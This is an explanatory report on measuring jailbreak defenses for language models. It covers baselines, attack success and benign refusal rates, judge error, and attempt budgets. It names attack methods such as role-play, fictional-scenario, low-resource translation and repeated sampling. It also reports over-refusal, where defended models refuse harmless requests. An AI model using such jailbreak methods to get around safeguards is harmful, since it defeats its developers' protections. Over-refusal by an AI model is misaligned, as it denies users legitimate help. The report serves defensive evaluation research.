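# Baselines and over-refusal in claims about jailbreak defenses

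## What a jailbreak-mitigation claim consists of

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon or for a message designed to steal passwords. A jailbreak is an input written to get such help from the model anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. The attacker tries to get around restrictions set by the system's owner, for example through safety training or a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In a related problem, indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the hostile instruction is in a web page or file that the model reads during the task.

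A defense is any measure added to reduce jailbreaks. The main claim in most papers and product announcements about defenses is that the model is now harder to jailbreak. This is a comparison, so the size of the claim depends on the system the defended model is compared with, called the baseline. The defense's effect on harmless requests also matters, because the easiest way to make a model harder to jailbreak is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

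### The main kinds of defense

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defenses into six stages, from training to the finished answer. Four broad kinds are enough to follow most of the literature:

- Retraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the model itself refuses more jailbreaks.
- Prompt changes leave the weights alone and alter the text the model reads, for instance by adding a reminder of its safety duties after the user's message.
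- Input and output filters are separate checks, often smaller language models, that block a suspicious request before the model answers it or a harmful answer before the user sees it.
- Intervention in the model's internal activity changes the computation while the model is writing, for instance by damping part of a layer's output.

Many systems combine these. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defense that wraps the user's message in markers, adds a safety reminder, and then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combines filters with probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity without changing it.

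Because of this mixing, evaluations should measure the whole system. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of filters, that a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both the filter and the model's own safety training. A filter that catches nine attacks in ten therefore adds no protection if the model would have refused those nine anyway.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim has roughly this form: on model M, defense D lowers the success rate of attacks A, as scored by judge J, from its level under baseline B. It also includes how many more harmless requests H the model refuses, how much its results on capability tests T change, and how much extra computation the defense takes. Besides the defense itself, there are seven things to specify, and published claims often omit some of them.

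Bayoumi and colleagues specify every part of the security half of their claim. Their model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The attacks are 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a public test set, and the judge is a classifier that HarmBench's makers trained for the purpose. The baseline is the same model with a plain assistant prompt. In this setup, the layered defense cuts the attack success rate from 34.0% to 9.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defense cuts the rate on the same prompts from 21.7% to 4.0%, so the result depends a good deal on the model.

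The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful or as a refusal. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite, write the attacker's task as a search in which the judge appears explicitly:

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the harmful goal and LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt. The judge looks at the response and the goal. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, explain that the judge should see the original request instead of the jailbreak prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the judge can no longer match the response to the intent. Judges also make mistakes, and the choice of judge can affect the score more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*,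 scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a stricter model.

The other half of the claim is about the defense's drawbacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Whether the new treatment is superior still depends on its side effects, and perhaps on its price and who can get it.

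Over-refusal, in which a system refuses or blocks a request it should have answered, is the side effect of a defense that users notice first. The measured rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers send. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, tested two defenses that work by changing the prompt. Both refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, a set of borderline prompts (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject), the same defenses raised refusals by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model. A refusal figure therefore tells the reader very little unless the test set is also given.

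A defense can also make answers worse without refusing anything, and it can slow the system down. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects for a defense that dampens the model's internal updates while it writes. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers to an everyday instruction, the defended Llama-3.1-8B won 50.50% of comparisons with its undefended self, about parity. It wrote 45.03 tokens (word pieces) per second, or 94.3% of the undefended speed.

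One claim can also contain several baselines. Cunningham and colleagues state that their system refuses 0.05% of production traffic (requests from real users) and that it uses 40 times less computation. The saving is relative to their own earlier filter. Compared with running no filter, the system adds computation.

### Attack success rate and benign refusal rate

Claims about jailbreak defenses depend mainly on two rates, both calculated from a table with four cells. Testers send the system a set of harmful requests written as jailbreaks and a set of harmless requests, then count how many of each it answers and refuses.

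| | Answered | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | a: successful attack | b: correct refusal |
| **Harmless request** | c: correct answer | d: over-refusal |

Attack success rate (ASR) = a / (a + b)

Benign refusal rate = d / (c + d)

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the judge counted a success. Luo and Han write it as the sum of the judge's verdicts (1 for a success, 0 otherwise) divided by the number of goals. The formula needs more care when an attacker may try each goal several times. Some papers instead report the share of attacks that fail, which Dang and colleagues call the defense success rate. The benign refusal rate is the share of a stated set of harmless requests that the whole system refuses, whether the refusal comes from the model or a filter.

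"Answered" in the top row means that the response is itself an instance of the harmful behavior, which is the only kind of response Bayoumi and colleagues count as a success. A reply that discusses the subject or argues against the request therefore goes in the right-hand column with the refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses three labels for this reason (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance) and combines the first two when counting harm.

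In this example with invented numbers, testers send 200 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless requests to four systems. The third system refuses three in four requests at random and passes the rest to the undefended model.

| System | Harmful: answered / refused | Harmless: answered / refused | ASR | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 80 / 120 | 970 / 30 | 40% | 3% |
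| Model with the defense | 20 / 180 | 910 / 90 | 10% | 9% |
| Random refusal, 3 in 4 | 20 / 180 | about 242 / 758 | 10% | about 76% |
| Refuses everything | 0 / 200 | 0 / 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The last system has the best possible attack success rate, but it is useless. The random refuser ties with the real defense at 10%, even though it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Only the right-hand column shows the difference between them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a paper on where refusal arises inside a model, states that a reduction in attack success "means nothing without its false-positive cost". Yet of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 measured attacks by success rate alone.

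Researchers have produced systems close to the bottom row. Dang and colleagues removed components of their defense one at a time to see what each contributed. Two of the reduced versions still stopped about 94% of attacks, so both would have passed an evaluation that measured only attacks stopped. But they refused 77.83% and 83.40% of borderline prompts. The full version stopped 97.00% of attacks and refused 1.43% of borderline prompts.

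Conversely, a system that answers everything has a benign refusal rate of 0%. Bayoumi and colleagues guard against this by also testing on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, which are worded to match its 250 harmless ones. Converted to counts, their results for Qwen show that the layered defense raised refusals from 24 to 49 on the harmless prompts and from 177 to 180 on the harmful ones, so nearly all the new refusals on these similar prompts were of legitimate questions. The defense helped much more on the HarmBench attacks, where successes fell from 102 to 29. A reader needs both sets of numbers to decide whether the drop in successful attacks justifies the extra refusals.

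A model that refuses many requests is not necessarily safe. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, another set of borderline and harmful prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. The harmful prompts here were plain toxic requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks, and the correlation is across different models. Within a single system, a stricter filter usually lowers compliance with harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

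Models differ this much before anyone adds a defense, so the defended system's benign refusal rate overstates how many refusals the defense causes. A fairer measure is the added refusals, meaning the rate with the defense minus the rate without it. In the invented example that is 9% minus 3%, or 6 percentage points. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports an extreme real case, in which the model RWKV-6 refused 32.0% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts both with and without the defense. The defense added no refusals because the detector that triggers it fired on none of the 100 prompts, though that result is compatible with a true firing rate of up to about 3%. Users of that system would still be refused on about a third of such questions, so both the total refusal rate and the added refusals belong in the claim.

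### Three baselines, three questions

"The rate without the defense" has so far meant the undefended model, which is only one of three baselines in use.

The undefended model is the same model without the defense under test. Comparing against it shows whether the defense does anything. The provider-default deployment is the model with the system prompt, filters and monitoring that its provider normally runs. Comparing against it shows whether the defense improves on what users already have. A competing defense is another published or commercial defense tested on the same model and attacks. Comparing against it shows whether the new defense is better than the alternatives.

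An "undefended" model may already have been trained to refuse harmful requests. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and the one from JailbreakBench, because their undefended models already refused nearly everything in them. Attacks succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, so even a perfect defense could show a gain of only a percentage point or two.

The answers to the three questions can differ widely for one defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full defense of Dang and colleagues let through 3.00% of attacks, compared with 61.86% for the undefended model and 8.14% for the best of seven competing defenses. The improvement is almost 59 percentage points over the first baseline and about 5 over the second. In the invented example, suppose the provider's default filters already hold the attack success rate to 12%, and a rival defense reaches 8% with the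 same benign refusal rate. The new defense's rate of 10% is then 30 points lower than the undefended model's, 2 points lower than the default filters', and 2 points higher than the rival's.

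## When two attack success rates can be compared

Each of these baseline comparisons subtracts one attack success rate from another. The difference measures the effect of the defense only if both rates estimate the same quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and the estimates are accurate, which they call measurement validity. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

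Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity by specifying what counts as success, a population of harmful goals, and the attack conditions, such as what the attacker can see and how many attempts each goal gets. It is the probability that an attack under those conditions succeeds on a goal from that population. The definition of success, the population and the conditions should all be the same for the baseline and the defended system. If testers develop their attack prompts by trial and error against the undefended model and then replay them against the defended one, the attacker has had feedback from only the undefended model, and part of any drop in the success rate may come from that difference.

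The goals also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found many that no provider's rules would forbid answering, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. On a test set like this, a defense can lower its attack success rate by over-refusing.

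### The number of attempts

Many evaluations allow several attempts at each goal and count the goal as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

since (1 − p)^K is the chance that all K attempts fail. With p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Ninety attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, although the model is no weaker than before.

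If testers allow more attempts against the baseline than against the defended system, they can credit the defense with an improvement it did not cause. Suppose a defense has no effect, so each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 with or without it. With 90 attempts per goal against the baseline and one against the defended system, the attack success rate appears to fall from 60% to 1%. Even with ten attempts against the baseline and five against the defended system, it appears to fall from 9.6% to 4.9%. A paper can make this mistake by copying its baseline figure from earlier work that allowed more attempts.

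Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but the size of the improvement still depends on the budget. Here a defense halves the chance of success per attempt, from 2% to 1%:

| Attempts per goal | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 90 | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| 400 | almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

All three rows describe the same defense. For this reason Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at a range of budgets. (Rankings of several defenses need equal budgets as well.)

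Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%, used different numbers of attempts. The higher figure came from generating 392 responses per goal and submitting the most promising one to the judge, while the lower figure came from a single response per goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

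They then sampled 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 generation settings, using 100 prompts and two sizes of Llama 2. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

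The average success rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to how a defense holds up against a persistent attacker. Suppose two defended systems both have a 20% rate on one attempt. On the first, a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate is still 20% after 49 attempts. On the second, every goal has a 20% chance each time, so the rate after 49 attempts is practically 100%. The formula for repeated attempts therefore has to be applied to each goal separately.

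Repeating a harmful request can succeed even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response each, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses each, at the default temperature of the software they used, half of the requests succeeded under the judge that checked for useful content. By their own informal reading, about 42% did. They suggest giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of asking again.

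The response budget can also change which attack looks strongest, and therefore which one a defense has to beat. On the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while a fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

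### Judge error

Even with identical attacks and budgets, the judge can create a difference between two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate for single attempts as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success probability. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge mistakes for successes.

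In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The judge must therefore recognize 76% of successes and wrongly flag 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. More of its errors on the second system are false alarms.

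A defense can shift the error rates in the same way, because it changes the text the judge reads. A filter typically replaces the model's answer with a canned message saying that the request was blocked, which is easy to recognize as a refusal. The model's own refusals often discuss the subject and add warnings but leave out the dangerous detail, which makes them easier to mistake for compliance.

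Suppose that attacks on the undefended model actually succeed 20% of the time, and that the judge flags 90% of the successes but also 15% of the failures. The measured rate is 0.90 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 30%. Now add a filter that blocks all of the failed attempts and none of the successful ones. If the judge never flags the block message as harmful, the false positives disappear and the measured rate drops to 0.90 × 20% = 18%. The measured rate has fallen by 12 points, even though attacks still succeed 20% of the time.

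False positives can also make a good defense look bad, especially over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successful. If those errors are independent and each goal gets 50 attempts, the judge will report success on 39.5% of goals even for a perfect defense.

### How far judges disagree

Judges differ in what they count as success as well as in how often they make mistakes. The simplest method, keyword matching, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed scoring how useful the response is to the attacker instead. In their method a language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1,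 the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The StrongREJECT rubric gives a refusal 0. It gives a response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, keyword matching overestimated the human score by 0.484 on average, while the rubric overestimated it by 0.012. The gap exists mainly because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals often also make its answers vague or incoherent.

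An average StrongREJECT score is not an attack success rate. Ten responses that each score 0.4 have an average score of 0.4, but their attack success rate is 0% if the success threshold is 0.5. Reporting one measure for the baseline and the other for the defense would break conceptual coherence, because the two figures measure different things.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects attack success rates by running eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with keyword matching, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with the larger model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The largest gap was between 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B, for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The classifier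 counted 94 of the same 150 cases (62.7%) as successes.

The responses explain much of this. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the harmful request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker.

These results do not show that any one judge is simply stricter than the others. For the fictional-scenario attack, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3-30B found a 37.3% success rate. The results are strong evidence that the choice of judge affects the measured success rate. They are much weaker evidence about which judge is right, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B against human labels on their data, and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select prompts.

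Other studies from 2026 do have human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 labeled responses. A classifier trained for the task recognized 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models with a short grading instruction recognized between 6% and 65%. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. If one of these chat models were the judge, a defense that made the target model apologize and then comply anyway would look like a success.

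Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failures. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled 330 responses that contained no outright refusal and found 73 successful jailbreaks. One existing judge flagged none of the 73 but was still 77.88% accurate, because most of the attacks had failed. Another flagged 98.63% of the successful jailbreaks, but only because it flagged nearly every response.

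Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same written rubric and the same 900 responses. The share they labeled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters caused most of the spread by labeling compliant answers as evasive, particularly when the harmful content was presented as fiction or a historical account. Without those three, the highest rate was about twice the lowest. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none compliant, while the study's reference judge labeled 128 compliant. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the responses because most were plain refusals. A team using Llama-3.1-8B as its judge could have reported that its defense stopped every attack. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge put in each category, which takes no extra work and would reveal an empty category.

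The table compares the attack success rates that different judges would report for the same responses. The judge figures for Gao and Huang and colleagues follow from their published precision and recall.

| Study | Responses | Rate by human labels | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 cases, translation attack | not labeled | 2.7% | 96.0% |
| Gao | 596 | about 45% | about 3% | about 53% |
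| Huang and colleagues | 330, no outright refusals | 22% | 0% | about 92% |
| Bin Safi | 900 | about 27%, from a sample | 1.0% | 24.8% |

Identifying a judge requires naming both the scoring method and the model that applies it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two labeled sets, one of them the 330 responses from Huang and colleagues. On those responses, the StrongREJECT rubric was 93.0% accurate when a version of Qwen3.8-27B applied it. Huang and colleagues had used the rubric with GPT-4o-mini, which was 80.89% accurate and recognized only 25.71% of the successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge in Mu's comparison was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other.

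### Whether a shared judge is enough

Any comparison should use the same judge for both systems, so that success is defined the same way for both. But the judge's error rates can still differ between the systems. The two systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60 had the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

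*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of human labels on this question. People labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. When harmful requests were sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. These cases were unusually hard because the researchers labeled only flagged responses, which left out many obvious refusals, so the near-chance accuracy does not apply to all responses. The variation between models is still a problem for anyone comparing them. Using a panel of judges did not fix this problem, because on some kinds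 of request the judges were almost unanimous and wrong.

There is less evidence on whether error rates differ between a model with a defense and the same model without it. Schwinn and colleagues did not test defenses, but they expect some to make judging harder. One such defense trains the model to produce garbled text in place of unsafe content, and keyword matching would count that text as a successful attack. Luo and Han included defended models when they compared four judges with human labels, and the HarmBench classifier was right 82.0% of the time. But an accuracy figure cannot rule out different error rates with and without the defense, as the 0.46 and 0.60 example shows.

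A better check is to have people label a sample of responses from each system, including some that the judge did not flag. The testers can then estimate TPR and FPR separately for the baseline and the defended system and rearrange the earlier formula to recover the true rate:

α ≈ (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for one system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for the other. Judges that detect refusals of harmless prompts need a similar check.

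Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false positives but does not add back the successes that the judge missed. Precision also falls as a defense makes successful attacks rarer. A judge that recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures has a precision of 95% when half of all attacks succeed, but 49% when 5% succeed. Testers who measured precision on the undefended model and applied it to the defended one would then report a success rate of 8.8% instead of the true 5%.

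## The undefended model as the baseline

Researchers have taken language models from different stages of training before release and called them undefended, unguarded or unrestricted. The choice of stage can change the starting attack success rate by tens of percentage points, which also changes the apparent effect of the defense.

### Kinds of undefended model

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, not to answer or refuse requests, so it may respond to a harmful request by writing more requests like it. Its attack success rate can therefore be low simply because it is unhelpful. Comparing it with a defended chat model would measure the combined effect of the defense and everything else the developer did after pretraining. Luo and Han start from chat models instead, as do Xu and colleagues.

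A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such models to write training examples for their filters. They also invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and graded those answers against an unrestricted model, meaning one without safeguards. No one got all ten questions answered with even half the unrestricted model's detail, and no one got more than six answered with a similar level of detail. This comparison measures the combined protection from refusal training and filters, so it can't show how much the filters added.

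The usual baseline is a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, retrained five such models to make their refusals harder to bypass. They call the original versions undefended, although attacks on them succeeded only 10.9% to 47.5% of the time on average. Their comparison therefore measures what the defense adds to existing refusal training.

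Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attacks succeed 95% of the time against a helpful-only model, 20% after refusal training, and 4% once a filter is added. The filter lowers the success rate by 16 percentage points. A paper that used the helpful-only model as its baseline could report a drop of 91 points, even though 75 of them came from the refusal training.

Chat models also differ a lot in how much refusal training they have. Xu and colleagues list a system prompt as the only alignment method for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had safety fine-tuning and filtered training data. When Luo and Han sent harmful requests with no jailbreak and allowed five attempts at each, 58% succeeded on the older model Vicuna and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Much of a defense's effect on Vicuna may therefore come from adding ordinary refusals that other models already produce.

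Even for a single model, testers have to decide whether to include a system prompt. Llama 2 originally came with a recommended safety prompt, which Luo and Han left out because Meta later removed it. A team that kept the prompt would be measuring a different baseline, though both teams would call it undefended Llama 2.

### Absolute reduction, relative reduction and residual rate

Once the baseline is settled, there are three ways to report the result:

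Absolute reduction = ASR before − ASR after

Relative reduction = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before

Residual rate = ASR after

The table compares three models with the same hypothetical filter, which stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The 86% in the top row is the attack success rate that Sharma and colleagues' figures imply for their model without filters.

| ASR before | ASR after (residual) | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
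|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 17.2% | 68.8 points | 80% |
| 20% | 4% | 16 points | 80% |
| 5% | 1% | 4 points | 80% |

The filter is equally good in every row. The absolute reduction would make it look 17 times better on the model in the top row than on the one in the bottom row, yet the top row's model is still the easiest to jailbreak after the filter is added. Someone deciding whether the finished system is safe enough needs the residual rate. The absolute reduction is the number of attacks prevented per hundred attempted, and the relative reduction measures how thoroughly the defense deals with the attacks that reach it.

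The term "defense success rate" has no standard meaning. Xu and colleagues use it for the relative reduction in attack success rate, while Dang and colleagues use it for the share of attacks that fail. The two definitions give similar figures for Dang and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate fell from 61.86% to 3.00%: 95.2% under Xu and colleagues' definition and 97.0% under Dang and colleagues'. But if a model's attack success rate starts at 5%, a defense that does nothing scores 0% under Xu and colleagues' definition and 95% under Dang and colleagues'.

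Coalson and Hong's results show how the figures can conflict on real models. The rates before and after are averages over six attacks, and the reductions are calculated from those averages.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 10.4 points | 95.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.2 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 27.4 points | 96.1% |
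| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 39.8 points | 97.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 42.9 points | 90.3% |

Gemma2-9B has the largest absolute reduction, but also the smallest relative reduction and the highest residual rate, so whether the defense worked best or worst on that model depends on the measure. Publishing the rates before and after the defense lets readers calculate both the absolute and relative reductions.

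Relative reductions become unreliable when the starting rate is low. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed against the undefended model, each attack the defense stops adds 20 percentage points to the relative reduction, so one chance success can turn 80% into 60%. If no attacks succeed against the undefended model, the relative reduction is undefined. Chance can also make it negative. When Luo and Han tested a filter that blocks oddly worded prompts, one attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 91% to 94%. A filter that can only block requests is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the three-point rise is probably random variation between runs.

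Averaging relative reductions over several attacks, as Luo and Han do, gives every attack the same weight. Suppose a defense cuts one attack's success rate from 100% to 50% and another's from 2% to 0%. The average relative reduction is 75%, but if each attack is tried 100 times, the defense stops only 52 of the 102 attempts that would have succeeded (51%). Luo and Han largely avoid this problem because the five attacks they use to compare defenses all have success rates between 91% and 100% on their two test models when undefended.

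### How attack selection sets the starting rate

The starting rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. Luo and Han ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and chose five effective ones of different types for testing defenses. On GPT-4o, the 19 attacks succeeded 31% of the time on average, and the chosen five succeeded 49% of the time. Our 80% filter would lower the success rate by about 25 percentage points on the full set and 39 on the chosen five.

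Coalson and Hong made a similar selection when tuning their method. They kept the four attacks that worked best against the original Gemma2-2B, because strong attacks show the differences between configurations most clearly. This raised the starting rate from 40.9% to 54.8%. Their main results imply that the finished defense lowers the rate by 39.8 points with six attacks and 53.1 points with four. The relative reduction hardly changes (97.3% and 96.9%).

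Choosing strong attacks is reasonable because testers learn little about a defense from weak ones, but attacks chosen for beating the undefended model are not necessarily the strongest against the defended model. Luo and Han acknowledge that their selection may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. They considered choosing attacks based on how well they worked against the defenses, but thought this could look like cherry-picking, and testing every attack against every defense would have taken too many resources.

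Selecting individual prompts is riskier than selecting types of attack. Suppose testers write 200 jailbreak prompts, each of which works half the time because the model's answers are partly random. They run each prompt once on the undefended model, keep the 100 or so that succeeded, and report a baseline attack success rate of 100%. If they then run those prompts with a defense that does nothing, about half will succeed, and the defense will appear to have halved the attack success rate. Testers can avoid this error by rerunning the selected prompts on the undefended model and using the new success rate as the baseline.

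If an undefended model already resists the attacks, a test can show almost no benefit from adding a defense. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, sent 94 prompt-injection prompts to each of ten small open-weight models. Six never complied, so no defense could have improved their scores. A score of zero isn't always evidence of good safety training, because the study counted an empty response as resisting the attack, and Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often returned nothing.

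A model can also resist one attack and fall to another. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an attack that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo never worked on OpenAI's o1-mini, but an attack that hides the request inside another task succeeded on o1-mini 68.5% of the time. Testers who used only one of these attacks would have reached opposite conclusions about whether o1-mini needed a defense, depending on which attack they chose.

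Training a model on the test set also lowers its baseline attack success rate. When Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench, which they also used for evaluation, average attack success on it fell from about 60% to 32%. If a developer has trained a model on a public test set, a defense tested on that set will show a smaller absolute reduction than it would on goals the model wasn't trained on.

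### The case for weak or old test models

Testers often want a model that fails frequently because it makes differences between defenses easier to detect. For example, one defense might stop 80% of otherwise successful attacks and another 90%. If both face 200 harmful goals on a model where attacks succeed 90% of the time without a defense, about 36 attacks get past the first defense and 18 past the second, which is a fairly clear difference. If attacks succeed only 5% of the time without a defense, the expected numbers are 2 and 1, and it would take 3,600 goals to get back to 36 and 18. Older models are also often cheaper to run, which matters when every combination of attack and defense needs its own test. Luo and Han give both reasons for testing defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

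A defense's gain on an older model may not carry over to the models people use now, because the defense can stop the same attacks as a newer model's own refusal training. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks are crude and 20 are subtle, and that a filter catches only the crude ones. All 100 succeed against an older model, so the filter cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20%, a relative reduction of 80%. A newer model refuses the crude attacks by itself but not the subtle ones, so its rate is 20% with or without the filter.

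Some attacks fade in this way. Luo and Han found that one well-known role-play template succeeded on every goal with Vicuna and on none with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A defense tested against it on Vicuna would get credit for blocking an attack that no longer works on the newer models.

An undefended model doesn't have to be old to have a high attack success rate. Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average against both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, compared with 59% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though much stronger models have since replaced them. Testers can therefore get plenty of failures from a fairly recent model, if they can afford to run it.

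### Evidence on transfer between models

Xu and colleagues tested five defenses, including a safety reminder in the system prompt, on two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the reminder's relative reduction in attack success was 31% on Mistral and 91% on Llama. On the attack that had beaten both models over 90% of the time, the reductions were 16% and 96%. The researchers attribute the gap to Mistral having little refusal training, which a reminder depends on. Luo and Han found a similar gap between their two older models, where a safety reminder lowered one attack's success rate from 93% to 59% on Vicuna and from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5.

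The effect of retraining can also vary widely between models. One of the rival defenses Coalson and Hong tested fine-tunes a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. It cut average attack success by 94% on Gemma2-2B but by only 17% on Gemma2-9B, a larger model from the same family.

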